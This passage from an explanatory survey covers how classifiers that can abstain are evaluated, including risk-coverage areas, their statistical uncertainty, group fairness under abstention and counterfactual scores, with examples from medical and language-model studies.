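AUGRC also weights accuracy against failure AUROC. A classifier with 90% accuracy and a failure AUROC of 0.90 has an AUGRC of 0.0140, and one with 92% accuracy and a failure AUROC of 0.85 has 0.0142. Here, two points of accuracy offset about five points of failure AUROC. This weighting follows from the formula and wasn't chosen for a particular application.

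### When the classifier stays the same

Many studies compare confidence scores for a single classifier. Accuracy is then the same for every score, and failure AUROC is the only part of the AUGRC formula that can vary, so AUGRC always ranks the scores in the same order as failure AUROC. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that AUGRC therefore can't serve as an independent check.

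Their study concerns the diagnosis of rare diseases. A program receives a patient's findings, such as seizures or short stature, and ranks the possible diseases. It then either endorses its first suggestion or leaves the case for review. Jiang and colleagues compared two confidence scores. The raw score is the program's score for its first suggestion, and the margin is the gap between that score and the score for its second suggestion.

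They tested these on their own retriever and on Exomiser, two programs that match a patient's findings to known disease profiles. Clinicians already use Exomiser, which ranks genes instead of diseases. They also tested them on BM25 and SapBERT, which link disease names in medical texts to entries in a standard vocabulary. BM25 matches words, while SapBERT compares numerical representations of the names.

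| Program | AUGRC, margin | AUGRC, raw score | Accuracy on the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever, very rare diseases | 0.317 | 0.343 | Margin 81.0%, raw score 45.8% |
| Exomiser, very rare diseases | 0.407 | 0.447 | Margin 29.0%, raw score 0% to 4.3% |
| BM25 | 0.102 | 0.113 | Raw score ahead by 8.2 points |
| SapBERT | 0.061 | 0.056 | Margin 92.9%, raw score 92.2% |

The range for Exomiser's raw score arises because many patients had the same score and the result depends on which of them the program picks.

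For BM25, the margin does better over the whole curve, but the raw score does better at 10% coverage. The evidence for the second result is weak, because the 95% confidence interval for the 8.2-point gap runs from −0.6 to 17.5. Jiang and colleagues therefore claim that the margin orders BM25's predictions better, but they claim no advantage at 10% coverage. The two measures also give opposite rankings for SapBERT, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

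The retriever's results show that AUGRC can also understate improvements at low coverage. Using the margin instead of the raw score raises accuracy on the most confident tenth of patients from 45.8% to 81.0%, which could decide whether a clinic uses the program, but AUGRC only falls from 0.343 to 0.317. Generalized risk can't be higher than coverage, so all coverages below 10% together can add at most 0.005 to AUGRC, whereas they can add up to 0.1 to AURC. A rare-disease clinic that expects to accept only the most confident tenth of the program's suggestions therefore learns little from AUGRC about the cases it would accept.

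Low accuracy also narrows the gap between a perfect order and a random one. Exomiser ranked the right gene first for 13.3% of patients with very rare diseases. At that accuracy, a perfect order has an AUGRC of 0.376 and a random order has 0.434. Ordering by the margin gives 0.407, about halfway between them, and ordering by the raw score gives 0.447, which is worse than random. A reader who saw only 0.407 and 0.447, on a scale from 0 to 0.5, could easily take them for similar results.

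### Choosing the range of coverages

Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for applications in which some ranges of risk or coverage are irrelevant. If a clinic's doctor can read at most three of every ten photographs, the classifier must answer at least 70% of them, so the partial AUGRC would average the generalized risk from 70% to 100% coverage. M then scores 0.125 and N scores 0.20, so they no longer tie.

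The range of coverages used to compute the area can affect published conclusions. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) repeated an earlier comparison of signals of whether a language model's answer to a problem is right. The original study had reported that one signal, a yes-or-no flag for whether entropy changes in a single direction during the model's reasoning, beat all the low-compute alternatives. The new study computed AURC over all coverages and again over coverages up to 73.7%, the share of answers with the flag in the original data. Across all the models and problem sets together, the claim failed with both ranges. On one problem set, it held with both ranges for one model and only with the shorter range for another.

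Even over a well-chosen range, the area is an average, so it can hide poor performance at a particular coverage. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) compared rules for deciding which predictions to withhold, and judged them mainly by the share of critical cases they missed. It notes that a rule can have a good area because it is best at coverages of 50% to 70% and still do worse at 80%, as happened in one of its experiments. A clinic that needs 80% coverage should therefore compare the systems' risk at 80% rather than their areas.

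Recent studies use different measures. The malware study reports excess AURC and failure AUROC, while *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports AURC and AUGRC. Reporting both areas is useful when two systems, like M and N, have the same accuracy and almost the same AUGRC but clearly different AURCs. The difference then probably comes from a few very confident errors, and a doctor can look at those images and judge how serious the errors are.

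## How uncertain are the measured numbers, and do papers compute them alike?

Selective accuracy, coverage and the areas under the curves all come from a finite test set, and another sample of inputs would give somewhat different values. If a classifier answers m inputs and gets a share p of them right, the typical size of the chance error in its selective accuracy is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / m).

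With 1,000 test inputs, an accuracy of 90% at 80% coverage is measured on 800 answers and has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. An accuracy of 95% at 5% coverage is measured on only 50 answers and has a standard error of about 3.1 points. The standard error formula is rough when there are so few errors. If 3 of the 50 answers are wrong, an exact 95% confidence interval for the selective risk is 1.3% to 16.5%.

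*Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* contains an extreme example of an uncertain measurement. The paper flags answers for which the model's uncertainty fell steadily, and for one language model only 3 of 500 mathematics problems were flagged. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy between flagged and unflagged answers ran from −26 to +78 points.

Coverage is an estimate too, because it is the share of test inputs whose confidence score reaches the threshold. A's 60% coverage has a standard error of 1.5 points, and B's 80% coverage has one of 1.3 points. Researchers often fix the coverage instead, for example by accepting the 800 most confident predictions, but then the threshold is an estimate.

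Trying many thresholds adds to the uncertainty, since one of them may look good by luck. Gogulapati allowed for this by splitting a 5% chance of failure equally among 315 rules (five confidence scores, 21 thresholds and three sample sizes). Certifying a risk of at most 5% then takes 171 accepted images without an error for each rule, compared with 59 if only one rule is tested.

### Comparing two classifiers on the same inputs

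When two classifiers receive the same inputs, the same hard cases tend to trouble both, so part of the chance error cancels in the difference between them. To use this, an evaluator needs the results for each input and not just the totals. Suppose A's and B's results on the 1,000 photographs overlap like this:

| | B right | B wrong | B abstains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 555 | 5 | 10 | 570 |
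| A wrong | 3 | 25 | 2 | 30 |
| A abstains | 162 | 50 | 188 | 400 |
| Total | 720 | 80 | 200 | 1,000 |

With an abstention penalty of 0.2, A's total penalty is 110 and B's is 120. Subtracting the two penalties photograph by photograph gives a standard error of 6.9 for the difference of 10. Treating the results as if they came from separate test sets would give 10.4. Even with the smaller standard error, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 24, so we can't conclude from this test that A is better at this abstention penalty.

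The break-even price of 0.25 is therefore uncertain as well. With these results, A is clearly cheaper than B at prices below about 0.18, and B is clearly cheaper above about 0.32. At a price of 0.2, a clinic would need about 1,850 photographs before the same lead per photograph was clearly above zero.

This subtraction doesn't work for selective accuracy, because A and B answered different photographs. An evaluator can instead use a paired bootstrap, drawing 1,000 photographs from the test set with replacement, keeping both classifiers' results for each, and recalculating both accuracies. Repeating this many times shows how much the difference varies. Jiang and colleagues report a paired interval of this kind for two confidence scores on SapBERT's predictions. The AUGRCs differed by 0.005, and the interval ran from −0.004 to +0.012, so they called it a tie.

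Resampling test inputs accounts for only one source of random variation. Retraining a network or rerunning a language model can also change its answers to the same inputs. In *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, two runs of one model gave the same answer on only 47.6% of 500 problems, although the runs also differed in how long the model could reason.

### How well a sample estimates AURC

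In AURC, the weight of an error depends on the input's rank among all possible inputs, and a test set gives only an estimate of that rank. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) defines the population AURC, the value an unlimited test set would give, and studies two ways to estimate it from n predictions. The first gives an error at rank k in the confidence order its usual harmonic weight, 1/k + … + 1/n. The second uses a logarithmic weight, −ln(k/(n + 1)).

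Each estimate multiplies each loss by its weight and averages the results. The harmonic weights give the usual AURC. The logarithmic weights are always smaller, especially for the most confident predictions, so they give a lower estimate. The two estimates approach each other as n grows.

Both are biased. For the harmonic weight of an input whose confidence score is at least as high as that of a share G of all inputs, the formula for the bias simplifies to

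bias = 1/n − (Gⁿ/n + Gⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1) + …).

The weight is slightly too large for most inputs and too small for the most confident ones. With 100 predictions, the excess is at most 0.01, and only about the top 3% of inputs get too little weight. For ordinary errors, the resulting bias in AURC is smaller than 1/n, so with 1,000 test inputs it is below 0.001.

Chance variation is usually a much bigger problem. If a confidence score orders inputs at random, the standard error of AURC is about √2 times that of the error rate, which makes AURC as uncertain as an error rate measured on half as many inputs. For a classifier with a 20% error rate and 1,000 test inputs, the standard error of AURC is then 0.018.

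Zhou and colleagues prove that the error of both estimates shrinks at least as fast as √(ln n / n). Under this bound, going from 100 to 10,000 inputs reduces the error about sevenfold, compared with tenfold for an ordinary average. However, the weight of the single most confident prediction hardly becomes more precise with more data. With 1,000 predictions, the mean squared error of the harmonic weight is about 0.001 in the middle of the confidence order and 1.6 at the top.

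They tested the estimates on image classifiers and on language models that predicted star ratings from Amazon reviews. They split each test set into batches of 8 to 1,024 inputs and compared each batch's estimates with the AURC of the whole test set. Both estimates got closer to that value as the batches grew. The experiment did not measure how well the test sets themselves represent new inputs.

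Zhou and colleagues also examined the training loss of Franc and colleagues, which equals AUGRC for ordinary errors, and found that it was consistently lower than AURC. Franc and colleagues had claimed that twice this loss is never below AURC. Zhou and colleagues disproved this with an example of five predictions in which only the most confident is wrong, where AURC is 0.457 and twice the loss is 0.4.

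The loss of Franc and colleagues nevertheless worked well for training. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it gave an AURC of 0.0447, compared with 0.0497 for the standard cross-entropy loss. Training with either AURC estimate also gave 0.0447.

In 2026, *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* used the harmonic weights to train language models. The reward is plus the weight for a right answer and minus the weight for a wrong one, so confident answers count most. The method ranks answers only within a training batch, which limits the highest weight to 2.3 in a batch of 5 and 5.2 in a batch of 100. Small batches therefore penalize very confident errors less than the population formula would.

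### Do tests on resamples say anything about new data?

Traub and colleagues ranked confidence scores by their average position over 500 bootstrap resamples of each test set, each the same size as the test set. Within each resample, they first averaged each score's result over several training runs, usually five.

Traub and colleagues then compared the scores in pairs with a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the 500 differences between two scores by size and checks whether the larger ones are mostly in the same direction. With 13 scores there are 78 pairs, so some would look different by chance. To account for this, they used the Holm correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until a test fails. Most of the differences remained significant, and they concluded that the rankings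 were stable.

The Wilcoxon test assumes independent observations from a symmetric distribution, as *Time for a change* (2016) explains. The 500 resamples all reuse the same images, so they are not 500 independent observations about new images. If one score beats another in 60% of resamples, that is weak evidence. Yet a simple sign test, which only counts wins, gives a p-value of 0.10 with 50 resamples and about 0.000005 with 500, even though no images have been added. The Wilcoxon test has the same problem.

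*Pitfalls of hypothesis tests and model selection on bootstrap samples* (Janitza, Binder and Boulesteix, 2014) explains why test statistics behave differently on bootstrap samples than on the original data. *Don't Pay Attention, PLANT It* (2024) applies the Wilcoxon test to resamples, but notes that the resamples are not strictly independent and relies mainly on bootstrap intervals.

The significance tests of Traub and colleagues therefore show only that another 500 resamples of the same images would probably give the same ranking. New images might give a different one, so chance in the test images may still explain some of the differences between the AURC and AUGRC rankings. To help settle this, an evaluator could take any two scores and count the resamples in which AURC ranks one higher and AUGRC ranks the other higher.

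A valid bootstrap test uses the spread of the resamples directly. *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators* (2025) describes a version that counts how often the lead in a resample is more than twice the observed lead. For A's lead of 10 over B, this happens in about 7% of resamples, so the one-sided p-value is about 0.07. Using more resamples only makes this estimate more precise. Estimating a p-value of 0.05 to within a tenth of its value takes 1,900 resamples, according to a formula in *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval* (2019).

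A sign test is also valid if it counts wins on separate test questions instead of resamples. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) shows that this version gives nearly the same answer as the bootstrap.

Traub and colleagues also found a few cases where one score had the better average rank but the Wilcoxon test favoured the score ranked next to it. This can happen when one score's rank varies more. For example, a score that comes third in six of ten resamples and eighth in the other four has an average rank of 5. A score that always comes fourth has a better average rank, but it ranks below the first score in six of the ten resamples. Traub and colleagues advise against choosing a score by rank alone.

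### The same curve can have several areas

Papers also compute the area in different ways. These are five values for M and N, all from the same ten predictions:

| Way of computing the area | M | N |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten selective risks | 0.303 | 0.149 |
| Straight lines between points, from 10% to 100% coverage | 0.243 | 0.139 |
| The same area divided by its width, 0.9 | 0.270 | 0.155 |
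| Logarithmic weights | 0.249 | 0.139 |
| Average of the risks up to 73.7% coverage | 0.370 | 0.117 |

The first four nearly agree on a large test set, but the last does not, because it leaves out part of the curve.

*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* states that it divides the area by its width. The researchers split 917 cell images into five parts, or folds, and tested on each fold a network trained on the others. With about 183 images per fold, the division raises the area by only about 0.5%. Combining the folds changes the result much more:

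| Classifier | Average AURC of the five folds | AURC of the pooled predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.0045 | 0.0072 |
| Ensemble of two networks | 0.0022 | 0.0020 |

The single network's area is twice the ensemble's by the first method and 3.6 times by the second. Pooling ranks predictions from five separately trained networks together, but a score of 0.95 may mean something different for each network. The researchers therefore ran their statistical test on the separate folds. The test gave a p-value of 0.028, but they urge caution because there are only five folds and their training data overlap. The ensemble did better in all five, which would happen by chance 1 time in 32 if each fold were an independent coin toss.

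Tied confidence scores can have an even larger effect. Suppose a classifier gives ten predictions the same score and two are wrong. AURC is 0.031 if the software lists the errors last and 0.486 if it lists them first. Gogulapati uses the expected value over all orders of the tied predictions, which is 0.2 here.

Tied scores made a difference between two methods harder to detect in Cochran's *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*. Cochran had registered a prediction that a trained filter would have a lower selective risk than the flag at equal coverage. Many answers had the same score, so the filter's threshold accepted them in large groups. For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, coverage was 87.3% instead of the intended 59.3%. The filter's advantage was 1.1 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 3.6. After Cochran broke the ties at random to match the coverage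 exactly, the advantage was 1.4 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 2.8. He chose this rule after seeing the first result, but the rule does not use the correct answers.

Papers can also differ in what they count as an error. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) includes questions that a language model should decline, and counts declining them as correct. Its AURC is therefore not comparable with one based only on whether answers are correct.

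An unstated range of coverages can also leave a published number ambiguous. Zhao's original study of the flag did not give its range, so Cochran computed AURC both over the full curve and up to 73.7% coverage. The model's uncertainty at its last reasoning step had a lower AURC than the flag in seven of eight cases (four models on two problem sets) over the full curve, and in six over the shortened one. This comparison was not part of the registered plan. Only the result for Llama 3.1 on GSM8K changed, with the flag going from slightly worse over the full curve (0.131 against 0.126) to slightly better over the shortened one (0.110 against 0.119).

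It is unclear from Zhao's figures which range of coverage he used. He reported the same AURC, 0.311, for the flag and for a count of how often uncertainty rose. This suggests a curve cut off at 73.7% coverage, since both signals put the same 221 answers first and differ only in how they order the rest. But the AURC he reported for a perfect order, 0.068, is closer to the value for the full curve (about 0.08) than for the shortened one (about 0.01). He published no code that could resolve the question.

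## Is it fair to compare classifiers that answered different inputs?

Researchers usually give two classifiers the same test set, but selective accuracy counts only the inputs each classifier answered. Even two classifiers with equal coverage may therefore be scored on very different inputs.

### Equal coverage on different inputs

Suppose a test set has 500 easy inputs, such as sharp photographs, and 500 hard ones, such as blurred photographs. Two new classifiers, G and H, each answer 600 of the 1,000:

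| Inputs | G answers | G right | H answers | H right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 96 (96%) | 500 | 475 (95%) |
| Hard | 500 | 400 (80%) | 100 | 75 (75%) |
| All | 600 | 496 (82.7%) | 600 | 550 (91.7%) |

G is more accurate than H on both easy and hard inputs, but H's overall accuracy is nine points higher because H answered mostly easy inputs and G answered mostly hard ones. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. If each classifier kept its accuracy on each group but answered equal numbers of easy and hard inputs, G would score 88% and H 85%.

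A clinic that buys a whole system gets both the base classifier and the abstention mechanism, which is meant to choose the right inputs to answer. H makes 50 errors and G makes 104, while both abstain 400 times, so H has the lower total penalty whatever the penalty for abstaining. Ranking H higher is fair if a doctor promptly reads every photograph the program declines. But an engineer who wants to know which base classifier is better at recognising disease can't tell from the overall scores.

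H's advantage also assumes that the penalty for declining a hard input is no larger than for an easy one. If the two penalties can differ, G's total penalty is 104 + 400ρ(easy) and H's is 50 + 400ρ(hard). G's total is then lower if the penalty for declining a hard input is more than 0.135 above the penalty for an easy one. This could happen if most of the blurred photographs come from elderly patients with cataracts, who would need a second trip to see the doctor. H gives no answer to four in five of these patients, which its 91.7% accuracy on answered inputs doesn't show. Rabanser and Papernot warn that an institution could deliberately defer people it would rather not serve and cite uncertainty as the reason.

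### Abstaining can widen the gaps between groups

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested how abstention affects groups within a population. They used five datasets in which a misleading cue often accompanies the right label. For example, doctors commonly treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a network that reads X-rays can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, some of whom may still be undiagnosed.

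The researchers trained ordinary networks, raised the confidence threshold and tracked each group's accuracy. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but the worst group's accuracy did not always rise with it. On MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% as overall coverage fell from 100% to 50%. The next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell. On the other three datasets it rose at some coverages and fell at others. Networks were already known to rely on misleading cues in these datasets, so the experiments show that abstention can have these effects, but not how common they are.

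To explain the results, Jones and colleagues gave each prediction a signed confidence, positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong. With a threshold of τ, the classifier answers correctly when this number is at least τ, answers wrongly when it is at most −τ, and abstains in between. For a class of symmetric distributions that includes the bell curve, they proved that a higher threshold raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below. Three bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 illustrate this:

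| Average signed confidence | Accuracy with no abstention | Coverage at τ = 1 | Accuracy at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 52.3% | 95.6% |
| 0.25 | 59.9% | 33.2% | 68.2% |
| −0.25 | 40.1% | 33.2% | 31.8% |

The first two groups improve, but the first gains more. The third gets worse because its confident predictions are wrong even more often than its other predictions. CelebA's worst group also started below 50% accuracy.

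Jones and colleagues compared each classifier with a benchmark that gives the same number of right answers and the same number of wrong answers as the classifier, but picks them at random from all the classifier's right and wrong predictions, regardless of group. If the first two groups in the table are equally large, the benchmark's accuracy on the second group is 76.7%, compared with 68.2% for the classifier. In the experiments, the classifiers also did substantially worse than the benchmark on the worst group. Nobody could use the benchmark in practice, because it requires the correct labels.

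Training to minimize the worst group's loss largely solved the problem. It made the groups' accuracies more similar before any abstention, and the worst group's accuracy then improved as coverage fell. However, this method requires a group label for every training example.

### Recent work on fair abstention

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that abstention can amplify existing disparities when models are most uncertain about under-represented groups. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes IFAC, which looks for unfair predictions as well as uncertain ones. IFAC first checks whether a prediction fits a pattern in which the classifier treats one group worse than others. If so, it finds the people most similar to the person being classified, ten from a reference group, such as white men, and ten from outside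 it. It calls the prediction unfair if the share with a good outcome differs between the two sets by more than 0.3. IFAC withholds unfair predictions that are confident and reverses those that are uncertain.

In one experiment, the classifier predicted whether people had a high income, and both abstaining methods aimed for 80% coverage. The table gives the share of high earners that each method wrongly classed as low earners, among the people for whom it gave an answer:

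| Group | No abstention | Abstaining when uncertain | IFAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 29% | 20% | 33% |
| White women | 57% | 62% | 47% |
| Black men | 57% | 65% | 61% |
| Black women | 62% | 80% | 62% |
| Other men | 36% | 16% | 38% |
| Other women | 52% | 43% | 40% |
| Accuracy for everyone | 81% | 87% | 84% |

Ordinary abstention raised overall accuracy by six points but widened the gap between the best and worst groups from 33 points to 65. IFAC reduced the gap to 29 points, partly by making more errors on men who had done well under ordinary abstention. Black women fared no better under IFAC than with no abstention. The figures for the smaller groups are rough, with standard errors of 7 to 28 points.

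Abstention doesn't always widen gaps. When Lenders and colleagues used the same type of classifier to predict reoffending, both abstaining methods reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly predicted to reoffend in every racial group, but the gap between groups stayed at 14 points.

Groups can also differ in how often they get an answer. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, measured the coverage gap, which is overall coverage minus the coverage of the least-answered group. They compared two confidence scores for networks that match photographs to written descriptions. One is the highest raw class score, and the other is the margin, its lead over the second-highest. Waterbirds shows land and water birds against land or water backgrounds, and NICO++ shows 60 kinds of object in six contexts. These are the results for one network, OpenAI's CLIP, with a coverage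 target of 80%:

| Dataset | Confidence score | Coverage gap | Risk in the worst group | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Margin | 13.3 points | 28.1% | 9.8% |
| Waterbirds | Highest raw score | 4.2 points | 26.1% | 12.2% |
| NICO++ | Margin | 6.1 points | 11.3% | 6.6% |
| NICO++ | Highest raw score | 6.4 points | 16.7% | 10.9% |

On Waterbirds, using the highest raw score covers the groups more evenly but makes more errors overall. On NICO++, it makes more errors with no benefit. Sahoo and colleagues also pasted birds onto new backgrounds. With the same prompts, the margin changed 1.4 to 1.7 times as much when the background switched between land and water as when it changed to another of the same type. The margin therefore seems to partly measure whether the bird matches its background.

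Adding random noise to a confidence score also shrinks the coverage gap, so a smaller gap alone doesn't show that a score is better. If the score were entirely noise, the classifier would decline inputs from every group equally often. Sahoo and colleagues therefore compared the highest raw score with a margin plus added noise. For CLIP on NICO++, at some noise level, the noisy margin did at least as well as the highest raw score on both the coverage gap and overall risk, and better on one of them.

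Coverage can also differ between groups because some are harder to predict. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied programs that predict whether pupils will answer a question correctly. At 80% coverage, the programs abstained on 15% to 18% of predictions for pupils in Years 5 to 8, and 22% to 29% for those in Years 9 to 11. The paper does not class this as unfair, since the programs abstained on no group more than its difficulty warranted. A school that wanted equal abstention rates would need a separate threshold for each year group.

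### When the mix of inputs changes

A classifier's rank can change on new data even if it treats each kind of input exactly as before. Suppose G and H move to a clinic where 80% of photographs are hard, and keep the same coverage and accuracy in each group. On 1,000 photographs, they would have these average results:

| | G | H |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 84% | 36% |
| Selective accuracy | 80.8% | 86.1% |
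| Wrong answers | 161.6 | 50 |
| Abstentions | 160 | 640 |

H used to cost less at every abstention price. Now G costs less at any price above about 0.23.

There is little direct evidence on how often real methods change places in this way. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* compared three uncertainty scores on the TN5000 dataset. The score based on the highest class probability had the best AURC, 0.031. Predictive variance and mutual information, which both measure disagreement among five networks, had AURCs of 0.036 and 0.045. But the study tested only mutual information on a second dataset, TN3K, so it can't show whether the order would have held there.

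It does show that a policy can perform very differently on new images. The program recommends a biopsy, suggests that none is needed, or leaves the image to a radiologist. Its thresholds were designed so that 80% of images would pass the uncertainty check. It left 31% of TN5000 images to a radiologist, but 63% of TN3K images. On TN5000, 95% of its biopsy recommendations were for malignant nodules, compared with 62% on TN3K.

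Part of this fall comes from the higher share of malignant nodules, which is 71% in TN5000 and 38% in TN3K. If the program had recommended biopsies for the same shares of malignant and benign nodules as before, this difference alone would have lowered the figure to about 83%. The rest reflects worse performance. The program recommended a biopsy for 58% of malignant nodules instead of 80%, and for 22% of benign ones instead of 10%.

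The policies' coverage also did not follow the expected order. The researchers tested five policies, designed to let 50%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% of images past the uncertainty check. On TN3K, these left 84%, 70%, 63%, 74% and 74% of images to the radiologist, respectively. The 90% policy left more images to the radiologist than the 80% policy because each policy also had its own probability thresholds for making a recommendation. An evaluator should therefore compare the coverage systems actually reach on the new data, not their targets.

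Gogulapati's *ShiftGuard* can't settle the question either, because it contains no experiments on shifted data. It does show a case where it is fair to compare scores that accept different inputs. All its scores use the same network, so at equal coverage any difference in errors comes from which inputs each score accepts. When each score accepted its 5,000 highest-ranked images out of 10,000, the entropy score let through 8 errors, and a score that also used the network's internal features let through 34. When each accepted 9,000, the counts were 281 and 286.

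### Reporting each group separately

An evaluator can report coverage and accuracy for each group, as in the first table for G and H. This shows that H abstains more often on the hard inputs, but it gives several comparisons instead of one ranking. Combining the group results into a single number can hide the problem again. For example, the difference in coverage between the easy and hard inputs is 40 points for both G and H, although G abstains more often on the easy inputs and H on the hard ones.

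Smaller groups also make the results less certain. H's 75% accuracy on hard inputs comes from only 100 answers. If G's and H's errors are independent, the 95% interval for G's five-point lead on these inputs runs from about −4 to 14 points. Sahoo and colleagues report a group's risk only if the classifier answered at least 25 images in that group.

The evaluator must also know which group each input belongs to and decide how finely to divide the inputs. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) objects that researchers usually check fairness only for broad groups, which misses differences between smaller ones. Even within a group, each classifier's own rule determines which inputs it answers. The 100 easy inputs that G answered may be the easiest of the 500, so its 96% accuracy might not hold for the rest.

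### Comparing only the inputs that both answered

Another approach is to compare two classifiers on the inputs that both answered. In the earlier example with 1,000 photographs, A had a selective accuracy of 95% and B had 90%. But on the 588 photographs that both answered, they were practically equal. A got 560 right (95.2%) and B got 558 (94.9%).

Almost all of B's extra errors came from the 212 photographs that B answered and A declined. B got 162 of these right and 50 wrong. A clinic choosing between A and B mainly needs to decide whether those answers are worth having, but this comparison excludes them. It is therefore better evidence about the base classifiers than about the complete systems, and only for inputs on which both classifiers were confident enough to answer.

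The shared inputs also change with each pair, so the results may not form a ranking at all. Suppose three classifiers each answer two of three inputs:

| Classifier | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Wrong | Right | Abstains |
| Y | Abstains | Wrong | Right |
| Z | Right | Abstains | Wrong |

Classifiers X, Y and Z have the same coverage and the same selective accuracy. Each pair has exactly one input that both answered, and on these shared inputs X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X.

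### Counting only the critical cases

When some cases matter most, an evaluator can measure errors on those cases alone. *Not Just How Much, But Where* did this for diabetic eye disease, using 39,970 photographs from three collections. It treated the two most severe of four grades as critical and measured the share of answered critical cases that the network classified as safe.

At 80% coverage, this share was 40.1% when the network withheld predictions by entropy, 33.9% when it used mutual information, and 30.2% when it used a score based only on uncertainty about the critical grades. For someone worried about missed disease, the share is more informative than overall accuracy.

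But the measure ignores false alarms, so a program that called every eye diseased would get a perfect 0%. Like recall on answered inputs, it also leaves out the cases the program declines. A program that answers 10 of 100 critical cases and misses 2 has a better rate (20%) than one that answers 90 and misses 27 (30%), but it leaves 90 seriously ill patients waiting for a doctor.

The thyroid researchers avoided the second problem by reporting what happened to every malignant nodule. In TN5000, the program recommended a biopsy for 79.8% of them, left 19.8% to a radiologist and suggested no biopsy for 0.4%. A clinic can then judge the delays and the missed cancers separately. It still needs the figures for benign nodules to see how many unnecessary biopsies the program would cause.

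## How would a classifier have done on the inputs it declined?

Comparing two classifiers on the inputs that both answered leaves out every input that either declined. Choe and colleagues propose treating each abstention as a missing prediction, one that the base classifier made but the evaluator cannot see. They compare classifiers by estimating each one's counterfactual score, which is the average score it would have received if it had been required to answer every input.

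Their main example is a customer choosing between two online image-recognition services. Each service has a free version, which declines some images, and a paid version, which answers them all. The customer can test the free versions on labelled images but wants to know which paid version is better. Selective accuracy and coverage describe only the free versions.

Withheld predictions can also matter when the fallback fails. A partly self-driving car may hand control to a driver who is asleep, and a radiologist may be as unsure about a scan as the program that declined it. Someone may then have to rely on the withheld prediction. Choe and colleagues also describe an agency that audits a program for predicting reoffending. Judges decide the cases that the program declines, but the agency wants to know whether the program itself is less accurate for some groups.

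### Filling in the missing predictions

Suppose a classifier answers 90% of 500 easy inputs, with 95% accuracy, and 30% of 500 hard inputs, with 60% accuracy. These are the average counts:

| Inputs | Answered | Answered right | Declined | Withheld though right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 450 | 427.5 | 50 | 47.5 |
| Hard | 150 | 90 | 350 | 210 |
| All | 600 | 517.5 | 400 | 257.5 |

The selective accuracy is 517.5/600, or 86.3%. If the classifier had answered every input, it would have got 775 right, so its counterfactual score is 77.5%. Selective accuracy is higher because three quarters of the answered inputs are easy, compared with half of all inputs.

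The last column assumes that, within each group, the classifier is as accurate on the inputs it declines as on those it answers. Under the same assumption, the 88% and 85% calculated for G and H in the previous section are their counterfactual scores. But the assumption fails if a classifier declines the hardest of the hard inputs. An evaluator therefore needs to compare inputs that are much more alike than those grouped only as "easy" or "hard".

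### When can an evaluator estimate the score?

One of the two conditions Choe and colleagues give is that predictions are missing at random. For a given input, whether the classifier abstains then carries no further information about whether its prediction is right. They prove that this holds whenever the test data are independent of the training data. The input fixes the base classifier's prediction, so whether that prediction is right depends only on the correct label, and the classifier abstains or answers without access to that label.

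The condition can fail if the classifier was trained on the test images and their labels, because it may then answer the images it has memorized. Choe and colleagues warn that developers often train large models on public datasets, and that customers of a black-box service may not know which ones. They suggest testing on unpublished data, such as a hospital's own patient records.

It can also fail if the abstention depends on something the evaluator cannot see, such as a patient's age when the evaluator has only the photograph. Economists face a similar problem with loans, where nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The loan officer may have known something about the applicant that is not in the file. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) therefore assumes a limit on how much default rates can differ between accepted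 and rejected applicants with the same file, and uses it to calculate a range for an algorithm's performance. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also gives ranges for some such cases, but it gives single estimates only under conditions like those of Choe and colleagues.

The other condition, positivity, requires every input to have at least a minimum chance ε of being answered. In the worked case, each hard input has a 30% chance. If the classifier declined all the hard inputs, there would be no answers from which to estimate its accuracy on them. The counterfactual score could then be anywhere from 47.5%, if every hard prediction were wrong, to 97.5%, if every one were right.

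### Bounds for A and B

If A and B use fixed thresholds, they never answer the inputs they decline, so we can only bound their counterfactual scores. Out of 1,000 inputs, A gave 570 right answers and withheld 400 predictions, so its score is 57% if all the withheld predictions were wrong and 97% if all were right. B gave 720 right answers and withheld 200 predictions, so its score is between 72% and 92%.

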